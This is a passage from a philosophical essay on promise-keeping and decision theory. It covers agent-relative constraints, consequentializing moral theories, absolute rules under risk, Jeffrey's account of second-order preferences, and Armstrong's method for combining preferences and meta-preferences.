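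Dorothee Mischkowski, Rebecca Stone and Stremitzer reported in 2019 that promises and expectations each had a separate effect, and that expectations mattered more when a promise had created them. But their participants were responding to written scenarios, so they gave up nothing by saying they would keep a promise. Dufwenberg, Giovanni Di Bartolomeo and Stefano Papa have since argued that Vanberg tested informal agreements more than one-sided promises, because both partners could commit themselves before they knew their roles. That makes Vanberg's experiment more relevant to Ruth, who agreed with her neighbour that each would help the other.

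None of these experiments shows whether the participants valued keeping their word or had only learned a useful rule. They dealt with strangers for small sums, and someone who had always found honesty profitable might keep a promise in the laboratory without thinking about it. We could learn more from Vanberg's design if participants could pay to switch partners or to avoid switching. Suppose Ruth has promised to roll and would suffer a penalty equivalent to $5 for breaking her word. With the same partner, she does best to roll and take $10. With a new one, she can keep $14 without breaking any promise of her own, so she would pay up to $4 to switch. If she is purely guilt-averse, a new partner with the same expectations is no better for her, and she would pay nothing. But if keeping her word is worth an extra $5 to her, she gets the equivalent of $15 by staying, and she would pay up to $1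 to avoid the switch.

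## Refusing to break one promise to prevent five

Ruth has promised to help her neighbour paint his house on Saturday. On Friday she learns that five strangers are each about to break a promise as important as hers. She could stop them, but it would take all of Saturday, and she can't reach her neighbour to ask him to release her. She keeps her promise and helps him paint.

The experiments on promising tested whether people care about keeping their word. Ruth clearly does. But if she cares about promises being kept, her refusal to break one promise to prevent five others from being broken seems mistaken, since five broken promises are worse than one.

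Philosophers distinguish between promoting a value and honouring it. Promoting promise-keeping means bringing about as much of it as possible, whoever does it, while honouring it means keeping your own promises, even if more promises get broken as a result. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) recounts that Robert Nozick drew the same contrast about rights. A "utilitarianism of rights" would require you to violate one person's rights if this prevented two similar violations. Nozick thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what you may do in pursuit of any goal, including fewer violations. Ruth can still promote promise-keeping in other ways, and she would make a phone call if it would stop the strangers.

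### Who breaks the promise, and when

A utility function can represent Ruth's refusal. If her own breach counts as −10 and each stranger's as −1, refusing scores −5 and breaking her promise scores −10, so she refuses.

With these numbers, she would break her promise to prevent eleven breaches. If she would refuse no matter how many strangers there were, we can let each further breach matter less. Suppose that n breaches by strangers together lower her utility by 9n/(n + 4). Five breaches still lower it by 5, a thousand lower it by about 8.96, and no number of them lowers it by as much as 10.

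Both functions are agent-relative, meaning they treat Ruth's breaches differently from other people's. A stranger with the same values would give −10 to his own breach and −1 to hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the usual explanation with the example of Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. A bystander has no good reason to prefer their two breaches to Abe's one, but Abe does, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises.

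Now suppose that the five later breaches would be Ruth's own. If she doesn't spend Saturday sorting out her affairs, she will break five promises next month. Each breach scores −10, so keeping today's promise scores −50 and breaking it scores −10, and the function ranks breaking it higher. But people who honour promises may refuse here too. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, considers someone who could tell one lie now to escape a situation in which she would certainly tell five equally wrong lies. He thinks an ethics of strict rules forbids the lie, and that this unwillingness to trade one violation against others is among its central features.

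To represent this refusal, the function has to refer to the time of acting as well as the agent. A breach today might count −10 and a later one −1, so refusing again scores −5. But a breach next month, which counts −1 now, will count −10 when that day comes. Ruth therefore has a different utility function each day, given by a single rule.

This can lead her to reverse her own choices at a loss. Suppose she has promised to drive her neighbour to hospital on Tuesday, and on Monday someone offers her a benefit worth 5 to borrow her van until Wednesday. By Monday's function, lending it counts only −1, so she accepts. On Tuesday the breach counts −10, so she gives up 8 to get the van back. She has kept her promise, but she is 3 worse off than if she had never lent the van. A person who honours promises would avoid this by treating the loan on Monday as already a way of breaking her word. To represent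 her, we would have to distinguish breaches that her present act makes unavoidable from breaches she would freely choose later.

### Restating moral theories as rankings

So far we have used these functions to describe what Ruth prefers, but some moral philosophers use the same method to restate theories of what people ought to do. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right exactly when no alternative has a better outcome. Theories that forbid Ruth to break her promise, even to prevent more breaches, seem to conflict with this view. To "consequentialize" such a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes on which consequentialism implies that the same acts are right.

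The philosopher James Dreier proposes redescription, as with the last mango: take whatever features of an action matter in a moral theory and count them among its consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then having broken a promise counts as a bad consequence. Dreier proposes this because people who deny consequentialism have to say that we should sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds paradoxical. They can avoid saying this if their theory has a consequentialist form.

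Douglas Portmore makes a related argument about utilitarianism, which has repugnant implications, such as permitting us to kill innocent people for slightly more pleasure overall. Yet many people find something compelling in the idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome. Portmore thinks we can keep this idea and avoid the repugnant implications by changing how we rank outcomes.

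I doubt that the new theory preserves the compelling idea, which was that it seemed odd to forbid Ruth to make the world better. She may still have to leave the world worse by a bystander's ranking, and the theory adds only that her own ranking puts her breach last. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* similarly argues that restrictions like Ruth's won't fit a theory that derives right action from good outcomes, so the project can't achieve its aim.

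Brown asks whether every moral theory has a consequentialist form. He represents a theory by the options it permits in each situation, and understands consequentialism as the claim that exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds yields those permissions. He proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same choice between worlds, the theory permits them the same options.
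- No moral dilemmas: in every situation, the theory permits at least one option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available.

Ruth's rule breaks the first condition. Suppose that in one world she breaks a promise and her neighbour keeps his, and in another she keeps hers and he breaks his. Under the rule, she should choose the second world and he should choose the first.

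An absolute rule can violate the second. If Ruth has carelessly promised to be in two places at noon, and breaking a promise is always wrong, then whatever she does is wrong. But a complete ranking of a finite set of options always puts at least one at the top, so no such ranking can represent this rule if the top-ranked options count as right.

Theories that permit less than the best option can violate the third condition. Suppose a theory permits any option that produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If three options produce 100, 80 and 120, the theory permits the first and third but forbids the second, because 80 is less than 80% of 120. If we replace the third option with one that produces 60, the theory permits the first and second, so the second has become right although the first is still available.

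A defender of restatement can answer the first point by giving each person a separate ranking. Brown replies that there would then be no single good that everyone ought to maximise. Combining the rankings into one list, with entries such as "this world, for Ruth" and "that world, for her neighbour", would not satisfy Brown's definition, which requires exactly one list to fit the theory. Nobody ever chooses between one of Ruth's entries and one of her neighbour's, so many lists that rank those entries differently against each other would give the same verdicts.

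This reply matters only for a moral theory meant to describe *the* good. Decision theory does not assume that Ruth's utilities can be compared with her neighbour's. Brown thinks the limits are good for consequentialism, because a view that could accommodate every rival would be uninformative.

### Does the ranking keep her reason?

A restated theory may give the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a theory on which acts are right because they accord with God's will, and God wills that we obey the Ten Commandments. We can restate it by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which she breaks one. Both versions forbid lying, but in the second, God's will no longer explains why lying is wrong.

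If we ask Ruth why she is painting the house, she will probably say that she promised her neighbour. She won't say that a world in which she breaks a promise ranks low. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that the rule against breaking promises looks arbitrary when it is restated as a ranking of states of affairs. If the aim is to prevent states of affairs that contain a broken promise, it is hard to see why it should matter so much that Ruth is the one who breaks it, or that she does so now. He thinks the rule is "don't break promises", which applies to acts, not "don't bring about a state of affairs in which you break one". The rule might hold because the neighbour is entitled to demand something of Ruth, or because we should respect people instead of trying to produce more of something.

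Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, propose a way to record such differences. As with Polite Pauline, they describe a moral theory by which properties matter in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. One theory might list "is a breaking of a promise", a property of the act, and another "leads to a world in which the agent has broken a promise". The two theories could permit exactly the same acts and still count as different, like two scientific theories that predict the same observations by different mechanisms. Dreier thinks little depends on which of two such theories we accept. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should disagree.

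Ruth's reason can also affect what she does in new cases. Suppose today's promise and the five later ones are all to her neighbour. She still can't reach him, but she is sure he would rather lose one day's help than five. If she keeps promises out of respect for his claim on her, she may break today's, because he would release her if she could ask. A function that mentions only who breaks a promise and when gives the same −5 and −10 as before, so it still ranks refusing higher. We can make the function also depend on whether the other person would agree, but we had to know her reason to see that this was missing.

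Portmore tries to keep both the reason and the ranking. In his Daily Nous guest post, *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, he describes "Kantsequentialism", on which I shouldn't murder one person even to stop the mafia from murdering five, ultimately because my victim is a person whom I have a duty to respect. This preserves the reason but leaves the ranking little to explain, since the duty already rules out the murder. This matters less if a utility function only summarises preferences, because then −10 was never Ruth's reason for keeping her promise.

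### When she isn't sure she promised

Suppose Ruth has tickets to a big game this afternoon but vaguely remembers promising to help paint a friend's house, as in a case from Tarsney. Suppose also that she regards promise-keeping as an absolute duty.

Dreier suggests giving a broken promise "lexically prior" weight when the duty is absolute. Ruth then compares her options by how likely each is to break a promise, and considers anything else only when they tie. She therefore stays to paint even if there is only one chance in a billion that she promised to. This violates continuity, as did her refusal to risk her word for any sum of money.

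Setting the utility of a breach at minus infinity is worse, because a one-in-a-billion chance of a breach then has an expected utility of minus infinity, the same as a certain breach, and the agent can't prefer the smaller risk. If keeping a promise is also worth plus infinity, and every option has some chance of keeping a promise and some chance of breaking one, then no option has a defined expected utility.

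Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three positions for someone who holds an absolute rule:

- Any chance of a breach makes an act wrong. Since Ruth might have forgotten a promise that conflicts with whatever she does, everything she does is wrong.
- Only a certain breach is absolutely wrong. Since almost nothing is certain, the rule almost never applies.
- An act is absolutely wrong if the chance of a breach is above some threshold, and below it a large enough benefit can justify the risk.

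Anyone who thinks that some things matter more than any amount of others faces the same choice. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* starts from the common view that you should save one life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, and examines what this view requires when the rescue might fail.

### Two permitted acts that are wrong together

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a problem with the threshold, which otherwise seems sensible. In its example, two skiers are coming down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot him. The rule allows you to kill someone who is trying to murder others, but never someone who doesn't realise the danger he is causing, and you can't tell which kind either skier is.

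Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting each skier, considered on its own. But it forbids shooting both, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is then 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. The acts don't interfere with each other, as they would if cutting either of two wires defused a bomb but cutting both set it off.

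Promises raise the same problem. If Ruth takes a hundred independent 1% risks of breaking a forgotten promise, she has about a 63% chance of breaking at least one.

We could say that the second shot becomes wrong once you have fired the first. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible if punishing the innocent is absolutely wrong. Millions of trials, however careful, will almost certainly convict someone innocent. If we count only the risks that each person has taken herself, a juror who once voted to convict on 96% certainty might need 99% to convict again, while the juror beside her needs only 95%.

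A second reply applies the threshold to each potential victim separately. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend an individualist approach of this kind in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). Each skier faces only an 8% risk of wrongful death, so you may shoot both. But Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. No resident faces more than a 10% risk, so with a 10% threshold the rule forbids shooting the man and may permit destroying the city.

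### Where the threshold might come from

The threshold also seems arbitrary. It is hard to believe that it is permissible for Ruth to go to the game if there is a 27% chance that she promised, but not if the chance is 28%. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and it is more likely to reach at least one level. Tarsney argues that nobody has a reason to choose a dominated option.

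Suppose that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary good and breaking one is worse than any ordinary bad. If Ruth made no promise, the game is worth 20 to her and painting is worth 5. With a 50% chance that she promised, the chances of doing at least this well are:

| | Promise broken | 5 | 20 | Promise kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paints | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Goes to the game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

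Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so she should paint. If the chance that she promised falls to 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting only 49%, so neither dominates. The threshold is therefore 50%, but it falls to 40% if there is a one-in-three chance that her team will lose and the afternoon will be worth −10.

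The argument depends on treating a kept promise as better than any ordinary good. If keeping a promise is merely not wrong, painting is worth 5 whether or not she promised. Then, whenever the probability that she promised is below 1, the game has some chance of reaching 20 and painting has none, so painting doesn't dominate. Tarsney says that this assumption about kept promises becomes unnecessary if Ruth is also uncertain enough about the value of her options in general. Without that uncertainty, his argument depends on a value that people who honour promises may not hold, since Ruth thinks it would be terrible to break her word but doesn't make promises just so that she can keep them.

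The threshold is also very lenient. A judge shouldn't feel free to punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that dominance sets only a minimum, and that other principles might demand more caution.

For the skiers, Tarsney suggests judging each choice separately, without adding up risks across choices. This fits the refusal to break one promise now to prevent five later, which also treats each occasion on its own. But suppose you can hit both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney thinks you still face two choices if you could also have shot either skier alone. If you could only shoot both or neither, he thinks you face one choice, and its 15% risk is too high. So whether you may fire that bullet depends on whether you could have shot the skiers separately, which he admits is very counterintuitive.

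### Giving a breach a finite weight

Tenenbaum rejects the idea that we should handle risk by multiplying the badness of an act by its probability. Multiplying makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of a value as possible, but rules like Ruth's apply to what a person intentionally does. On his view, risk changes which act she is performing. Going to the game when you suspect that you promised to be elsewhere is a different act from breaking a promise you remember, and we can ask directly whether it shows enough respect for the friend. This explains why risk matters to someone who honours promises, but not how much suspicion makes going to the game wrong.

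Huemer prefers to give up infinite weights. If Ruth assigns a breach a value of −1,000, a 1% risk of one has a value of −10. When two such risks each bring a separate benefit worth more than 10, the benefits together outweigh the combined −20, so taking both risks is also worthwhile and the conflict between single acts and pairs disappears. But a large enough benefit now justifies even a certain breach. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about strict moral rules.

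Ruth can refuse however many strangers there are, even if her own breach has a finite weight. Suppose we use the function that gives n of the strangers' breaches a value of −9n/(n + 4), and set the value of her own breach at −1,000. She then never breaks her promise for certain to prevent theirs, but she accepts small risks of breaking it. She accepts a risk of up to 0.5% to prevent five breaches, and never more than 0.9% to prevent any number. Continuity holds, and the risk threshold comes from her values instead of a separate rule.

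This function has its own drawback. If a thousand strangers are about to break their promises and nobody else is, Ruth will accept a risk of almost 0.9% to stop them. But if another thousand, whom she can't reach, are about to do the same, stopping the first thousand reduces her loss only from about 8.98 to 8.96. She will then accept a risk of only about 0.002%, even though she could prevent just as many breaches.

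## The smoker who wishes he did not want to smoke

A smoker prefers smoking to abstaining but wishes he preferred abstaining. The case comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). A psychologist's summary of research on such wishes, *second order preferences*, adds Frankenstein's monster, who wishes he didn't want to be human, and Goethe's Werther, who wishes he didn't love Charlotte.

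In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it. Frankfurt thought that part of being a person is caring about which of our desires move us to act. He called someone who doesn't care a wanton. A wanton may crave the drug just as much, but he doesn't mind whether he acts on the craving. If the unwilling addict takes the drug, he can say that the craving moved him against his will.

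Sen wrote in *Rational Fools* that we need "rankings of preference rankings" to express our moral judgments. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". She ranks lamb above the vegetarian dish, but she would prefer to have a ranking with the vegetarian dish on top. Sen doubted that a single ranking could express both kinds of preference, and he called a person who had only one ranking a rational fool. In Jeffrey's theory one ranking is enough, because the things it ranks can include the person's own preferences.

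### Ranking propositions

Savage's theory distinguishes acts, states of the world and outcomes, while Jeffrey's uses only propositions, such as "it rains on Saturday", "I smoke tonight" and "I want to smoke". An agent has a degree of belief in each proposition and finds each more or less desirable. An act is a proposition she can make true.

The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways it could be true:

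Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p),

where the pᵢ are ways that exclude one another and together cover every case, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of each if p is true. Suppose that if it rains on Saturday, there is a 3/4 chance that the neighbour works on the boat indoors, worth 8 to him, and a 1/4 chance that he does nothing, worth 4. Rain then has a desirability of 7. We could go on to split "works on the boat indoors" into finer cases, and its 8 would have to be their average.

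Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, the theory has two special axioms, which *Decision Theory* sets out. One of them, averaging, applies to propositions that can't both be true. If the neighbour prefers q to p, he must rank "p or q" between them, and if he is indifferent between p and q, he must be indifferent between all three. So no proposition can be better or worse than every way in which it could come true.

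The other axiom, impartiality, uses a test for equal probability. Suppose he is indifferent between p and q, and r is something better that excludes both. If he is also indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r", he must think p and q equally likely, since otherwise he would prefer whichever combination gave r the better chance. The axiom requires him to remain indifferent if we replace r with any other proposition that meets the same conditions. Jeffrey acknowledged its weaker appeal: "The axiom is there because we need it". The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that anyone whose preferences over a suitably rich set of propositions meet these conditions ranks those propositions as if by Jeffrey's formula.

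In this theory, an agent ranks only propositions that she thinks have some chance of being true, so she never has to rank a draw that Ann is certain to win, or any of Savage's other impossible acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls this austerity and defends the theory on that ground. It also defends the theory on the ground of richness, the requirement that a model cover every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about herself. One reader replied that Savage's theory can be just as rich if we broaden what counts as a state or a consequence. That seems right, but each time we do, we add more impossible acts for the agent to rank.

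### Both preferences in one function

Suppose the neighbour gives these desirabilities to the four ways his evening could go, with his estimate of how likely each is in brackets:

| | He wants to smoke | He wants to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| He smokes | 5 (80%) | 1 (1%) |
| He abstains | 3 (15%) | 8 (4%) |

For the smoker, the best evening is one on which he doesn't smoke and doesn't miss it. Abstaining while craving a cigarette is unpleasant, and smoking without wanting to is worse.

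To value smoking, we average over the top row, and to value abstaining, over the bottom one:

Des(smokes) = (80 × 5 + 1 × 1) / 81 ≈ 4.95

Des(abstains) = (15 × 3 + 4 × 8) / 19 ≈ 4.05

For the two desires, we average down the columns:

Des(wants to smoke) = (80 × 5 + 15 × 3) / 95 ≈ 4.68

Des(wants to abstain) = (1 × 1 + 4 × 8) / 5 = 6.6

The smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but he would rather want to abstain than want to smoke. These preferences don't contradict each other because they compare different pairs of propositions. He would contradict himself if he also preferred abstaining to smoking.

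The example works only because the smoker gives some probability to wanting to abstain. If he were certain that he wanted to smoke, "I want to abstain" would have probability zero and no place in his ranking, even though that is when he might most wish it were true. We can avoid this problem by adding dates to the propositions, since he can be sure what he wants tonight but unsure what he will want next year.

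The percentages cause a further difficulty. Suppose he thinks abstaining would be a good sign that he had lost the craving, so the figures in the bottom row are 10% and 9% instead of 15% and 4%. Abstaining is then worth (10 × 3 + 9 × 8) / 19, or about 5.4, which beats smoking. But abstaining tonight doesn't remove the craving, and if he has it, he will get 3 instead of 5. As Joyce recounts, supporters of causal decision theory object that Jeffrey's account doesn't properly distinguish what an act causes from what it is merely evidence for. They would hold the craving fixed and compare the two acts within each column. This requires no change to the desirabilities in the table or to his wish to be different.

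Jeffrey's theory also fixes the numbers less firmly than von Neumann's does. Take three outcomes, together covering every possibility, with two sets of probabilities and desirabilities:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | probability 1/3, desirability 1 | probability 1/4, desirability 4/3 |
| Middle | probability 1/3, desirability 2 | probability 1/3, desirability 2 |
| Best | probability 5/15, desirability 3 | probability 5/12, desirability 12/5 |

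Both sets rank the three outcomes, and every combination such as "worst or best", in the same order. But in the first set the step from worst to middle equals the step from middle to best, while in the second it is 5/3 as large. The outcomes are also equally likely in one set but not in the other. This is a problem for economists who want to infer beliefs from preferences. Joyce answers that we shouldn't expect preferences alone to reveal beliefs, and that we can get unique numbers by also asking the agent which propositions she thinks are more probable.

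### Does the higher preference have authority?

The table shows that the neighbour's two preferences are consistent, but a friend who wants to help him may ask which one to support. Frankfurt's addict seems to have settled this for himself. If his wish not to want the drug is more truly his own than his desire for it, perhaps he ought to act on that wish whenever the two conflict.

But the neighbour wishes that he wanted to abstain, and abstaining tonight wouldn't give him that. If he puts the cigarette away while craving it, he gets 3, not 8. His wish does give him a reason to change what he wants. Suppose that ten evenings without a cigarette would cure him. Each lowers his utility by 5 − 3 = 2, so he loses 20 in total. Every evening afterwards is worth 8 instead of 5, so if we can add up evenings in this way, he is better off overall after the seventh. His ordinary ranking is therefore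 enough to justify the cure, without a rule that higher preferences always take priority.

Such a rule would also give bad advice to some people. A. C. W. Bethel imagined a man who wants a Porsche, wants not to want one, and concludes that he should get rid of the second desire because it is spoiling his fun. Someone brought up to be ashamed of dancing might reasonably decide the same. If higher-order preferences always took priority, a third-order preference would override a second-order one, so we couldn't know what anyone should do until we had found their highest-order preference. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires, and that adding them to a conflict just increases the number of competing desires.

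Watson seems right that a wish doesn't gain authority merely by being about another wish. It may gain some by surviving reflection, or by fitting the rest of what a person cares about, and we could add such facts to the table as further propositions. For example, "He acts on a desire he endorses" could get its own desirability. But that number would only measure how much he prefers acting on endorsed desires, and someone who doubts that he ought to care about endorsement could doubt the number too. Jeffrey (1999) wrote of the probability calculus that "mere logic does not tell us how to make up our minds", though it helps us spot inconsistencies, and the same is true of the axioms of desirability.

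Some people care more about what they choose than about what they want. In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025), an agent likes a preference if she prefers behaving as if she held it. She likes preferring x to y, for example, if she values willingly giving up y for x more than giving up x for y. A smoker like this could get something he values tonight by turning down a cigarette he badly wants, and he might even prefer being offered one to finding none in the house. Jeffrey's smoker, by contrast, would be glad to find none if that helped him lose the craving.

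Ruth could be in either position about cooperation. She might find her neighbour tiresome, prefer to work alone, and wish she enjoyed working with him. Or she might not mind her reluctance, and value choosing to work with him despite it.

### Valuing cooperation without describing every atom

Jeffrey's propositions can be as broad as "we build the boat together". In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski uses this to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, each possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, an agent's preferences are a function from these worlds to numbers, and a computer could calculate the function to any desired accuracy. If Ruth values cooperation, her utility function must therefore contain a way to detect cooperation in an arrangement of particles. But she valued cooperation before she had heard of particles,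 and she has no way to do this.

Demski starts instead from things the agent can think about. Tables, quarks and cooperation all have the same status, because the agent infers them from experience. The agent assigns values directly to events, and these values only have to satisfy Jeffrey's formula. The events need not be made up of complete worlds, since any description, however long, might leave room for another detail.

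Ruth, for instance, can give building together a value of 1 before she considers how it might go. Later she distinguishes two cases. Building together is worth 1.1 if her neighbour comes gladly, and 0.6 if he comes only because his wife insists. If she puts their chances at 80% and 20%, the average is 0.88 + 0.12 = 1, so she can keep her original value. If she now thinks the two cases are equally likely, the value falls to 0.85.

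Demski argues against computability with the example of a button. Pressing it at least once is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A computer could try to work out the value of an endless history by checking each day in turn for a press, but if there is none, it will never finish, because a press could always come later. The function is therefore not computable, although the preference is easy to understand.

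An agent can still update her expectations without evaluating any endless history. Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. She starts with a 1/4 chance that she never presses, a 3/8 chance that she presses on the first day, 3/16 on the second, and so on, halving each day. The prospect is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. After one day without a press, the chance that she never presses rises to 2/5 and the prospect is worth 2. After two days, it is worth about −1.4. If she can press the button today, she can see that pressing is worth 10.

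In a critical review posted under the essay, a reader agrees that physics is the wrong language for most preferences, but finds only a hint of a solution. A full solution would need a language for the propositions, a rule for how observations change their values, and a proof that the result gives useful guidance. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable preferences, and points out that updating isn't always as easy as in the example. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can simulate this for as many days as we like, but no computer can calculate the probability that the button ever gets pressed.

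Preferences like these can also leave an agent with no best plan. If pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, then waiting one more day is always slightly better, but waiting forever is worst of all. Demski grants that an agent might keep putting it off while sincerely believing that she will eventually press. He wants to allow such preferences anyway, to avoid excluding any that people may really have.

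Another reply is to keep utility functions but define them on worlds as the agent pictures them. Ruth's worlds would contain people, boats and promises, and she would need physics only to predict what happens to them. We have described her outcomes this way all along, so valuing cooperation doesn't require her to give up a utility function. Demski's approach has an advantage when her picture changes, because she can add a distinction without having started from a complete list of worlds. But his formula doesn't tell her how to value the new cases. If she learns that her neighbour secretly hired someone to do his share, she has to decide for herself whether the two of them built the boat together.

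Jeffrey's theory also makes it harder to tell whether an agent values cooperation for its own sake, because it gives each proposition a single desirability that includes whatever the agent expects to come with it. "We build together" could be worth 1 to Ruth because she likes company or because she expects a favour in return. To tell which, we have to ask her about a longer proposition, "We build together and no favour follows."

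### The pill

The smoker would take a pill that made him want to abstain. In an example Eliezer Yudkowsky often uses, Gandhi refuses a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people.

Suppose he now values each killing at −100, and would kill one person if he took the pill. After taking it, he would value that killing at +10. But he has to decide before taking it, and by his present values taking the pill leads to −100 and refusing it leads to 0. The later +10 doesn't count unless he already cares about satisfying whatever desires he may come to have.

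The smoker applies the same rule and gets the opposite answer. By his present values, a contented evening without smoking is worth 8 and an evening of smoking only 5. Neither man has to think that changing his values is good or bad in itself.

For the same reason, a peaceful man might accept the pill. If a terrorist will kill ten people unless the man takes it, taking it has a utility of −100 and refusing has a utility of −1,000. MacIntosh's agents also adopt a new aim because it serves an old one. They come to care about keeping their word because people who care about it get better harvests.

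To test whether he also has a preference about his own preferences, suppose that after taking the pill he would spend the rest of his life in a comfortable cell, unable to harm anyone, and that taking it would pay for a hospital. If he cares only about how many people live, he should take it. If he would still refuse, he minds being someone who wants to kill, even if he never kills anyone. Ruth could ask herself whether she would take a pill that removed her liking for cooperation but left her cooperating out of habit.

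### Putting preferences and meta-preferences together

Stuart Armstrong, who studies how an AI system could learn what people value, has proposed a way to combine a person's preferences and meta-preferences into one utility function. He begins with basic preferences, which are judgements the person makes in her own mental model of the world, for instance that one outcome is better than another, that an action was a mistake, or that someone is behaving foolishly. Meta-preferences are similar judgements about preferences or how to combine them.

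He collects these preferences only from reasonable situations, real or imagined. He counts the desire for sushi that Ruth would have had on walking past the restaurant, but not what she would endorse after brain surgery, because enough interference could make almost anyone endorse almost anything. He then weights each preference by how strongly she holds it, lets her meta-preferences alter the weights, and adds up the results.

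Suppose the neighbour's liking for cigarettes has weight 6 and his concern for his health has weight 4. Smoking satisfies the first and abstaining satisfies the second, so smoking wins by 6 to 4. He also has a meta-preference, of strength 3, against his liking for cigarettes. If we subtract this from the weight of that liking, abstaining wins by 4 to 3. With a meta-preference of strength 1, smoking would still win by 5 to 4.

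Jeffrey's function recorded the smoker's wish but still ranked smoking highest. Armstrong's method uses the wish to change the ranking, so it gives the higher preference some authority, in proportion to its strength. That authority comes from the rule for combining weights, not from anything we found in the neighbour. Armstrong accepts that several of his choices are somewhat arbitrary. A person's strong meta-preferences can change the method itself, and Armstrong hopes that different starting points will all give acceptable results, even if none is the best.

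One objection is that some people have terrible or ignorant meta-preferences. A man who thinks kindness is weakness may want to be rid of his own kindness. Armstrong would give meta-preferences less weight in such cases, but somebody has to judge which cases these are, and the man himself would disagree that his is one of them.

Adding scores doesn't suit every preference. Ruth wants to be both honest and kind, and she may not think that great honesty makes up for a complete lack of kindness. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests a smooth minimum, such as −ln(e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ), which stays close to the lower of two scores but changes gradually. Suppose one way of life scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores favours the first by 10 to 8, but the smooth minimum favours the second by about 3.3 to 0.

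Unlike a sum, a smooth minimum can rank lives differently depending on where each scale has its zero. If we add 5 to every kindness score, the first life's scores become 10 and 5, and the second's become 4 and 9. Their smooth minimums are about 5 and 4, so the first life now ranks higher. Armstrong therefore needs a natural zero for each of these preferences, and he looks for it in how the person sees her present situation.

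The smoker's utility function combines simpler ones. In *Meta-utility function*, Yudkowsky uses the title term for any function built this way, including that of an agent that pursues one goal or another depending on whether someone has pressed a switch. We can treat the smoker's craving as the switch. While it is on, smoking gets 5 and abstaining 3, and while it is off, they get 1 and 8. He would like to turn it off, because the best he can do is then 8 instead of 5. If we add 3 to both numbers for the evenings when he craves a cigarette, they become 8 and 6. He still smokes when he has the craving and abstains when he doesn't, but he no longer cares whether he has it. His wish to be different therefore depends entirely on how we set the numbers in one column relative to those in the other, which we can't work out from his choices within each column.

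### How much is one value worth in units of another?

A similar problem arises for anyone who wants to add up values but is unsure how much each should count. Suppose Ruth has a scale for honesty and a scale for kindness. She thinks it equally likely that a unit of kindness is worth two units of honesty and that it is worth half a unit. The natural thing to do is to take the average. If a unit of honesty counts as 1, a unit of kindness is worth

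0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25.

But she could just as well have counted a unit of kindness as 1. Honesty is then worth either 0.5 or 2, which averages to 1.25. Averaging favours whichever value she didn't use as the unit. Given a choice between one more unit of honesty and one more of kindness, she therefore picks kindness by the first calculation and honesty by the second, although her opinions are the same in both.

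She could take the geometric mean of the two possible ratios, √(2 × 0.5) = 1, which makes the two values equal whichever is the unit. Or she could make the weights add up to 1 in each case. Kindness then gets 2/3 and honesty 1/3 if kindness counts double, and the reverse if honesty does, so each averages 1/2.

These repairs agree only because the example is symmetrical. Suppose she is 80% sure that kindness counts ten times as much as honesty, and 20% sure of the reverse. The geometric mean, weighted by these probabilities, makes kindness count about 4 times as much as honesty. If we instead scale the weights on kindness and honesty to add up to 1 before averaging, the ratio is about 2.9. Both repairs meet the requirement that the answer not depend on the choice of unit, so we can't use that requirement to choose between them.

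It is also tempting to let the options set the scale, by stretching each value so that it runs from 0 for the worst option available to 1 for the best. Suppose Ruth can choose among these:

| | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

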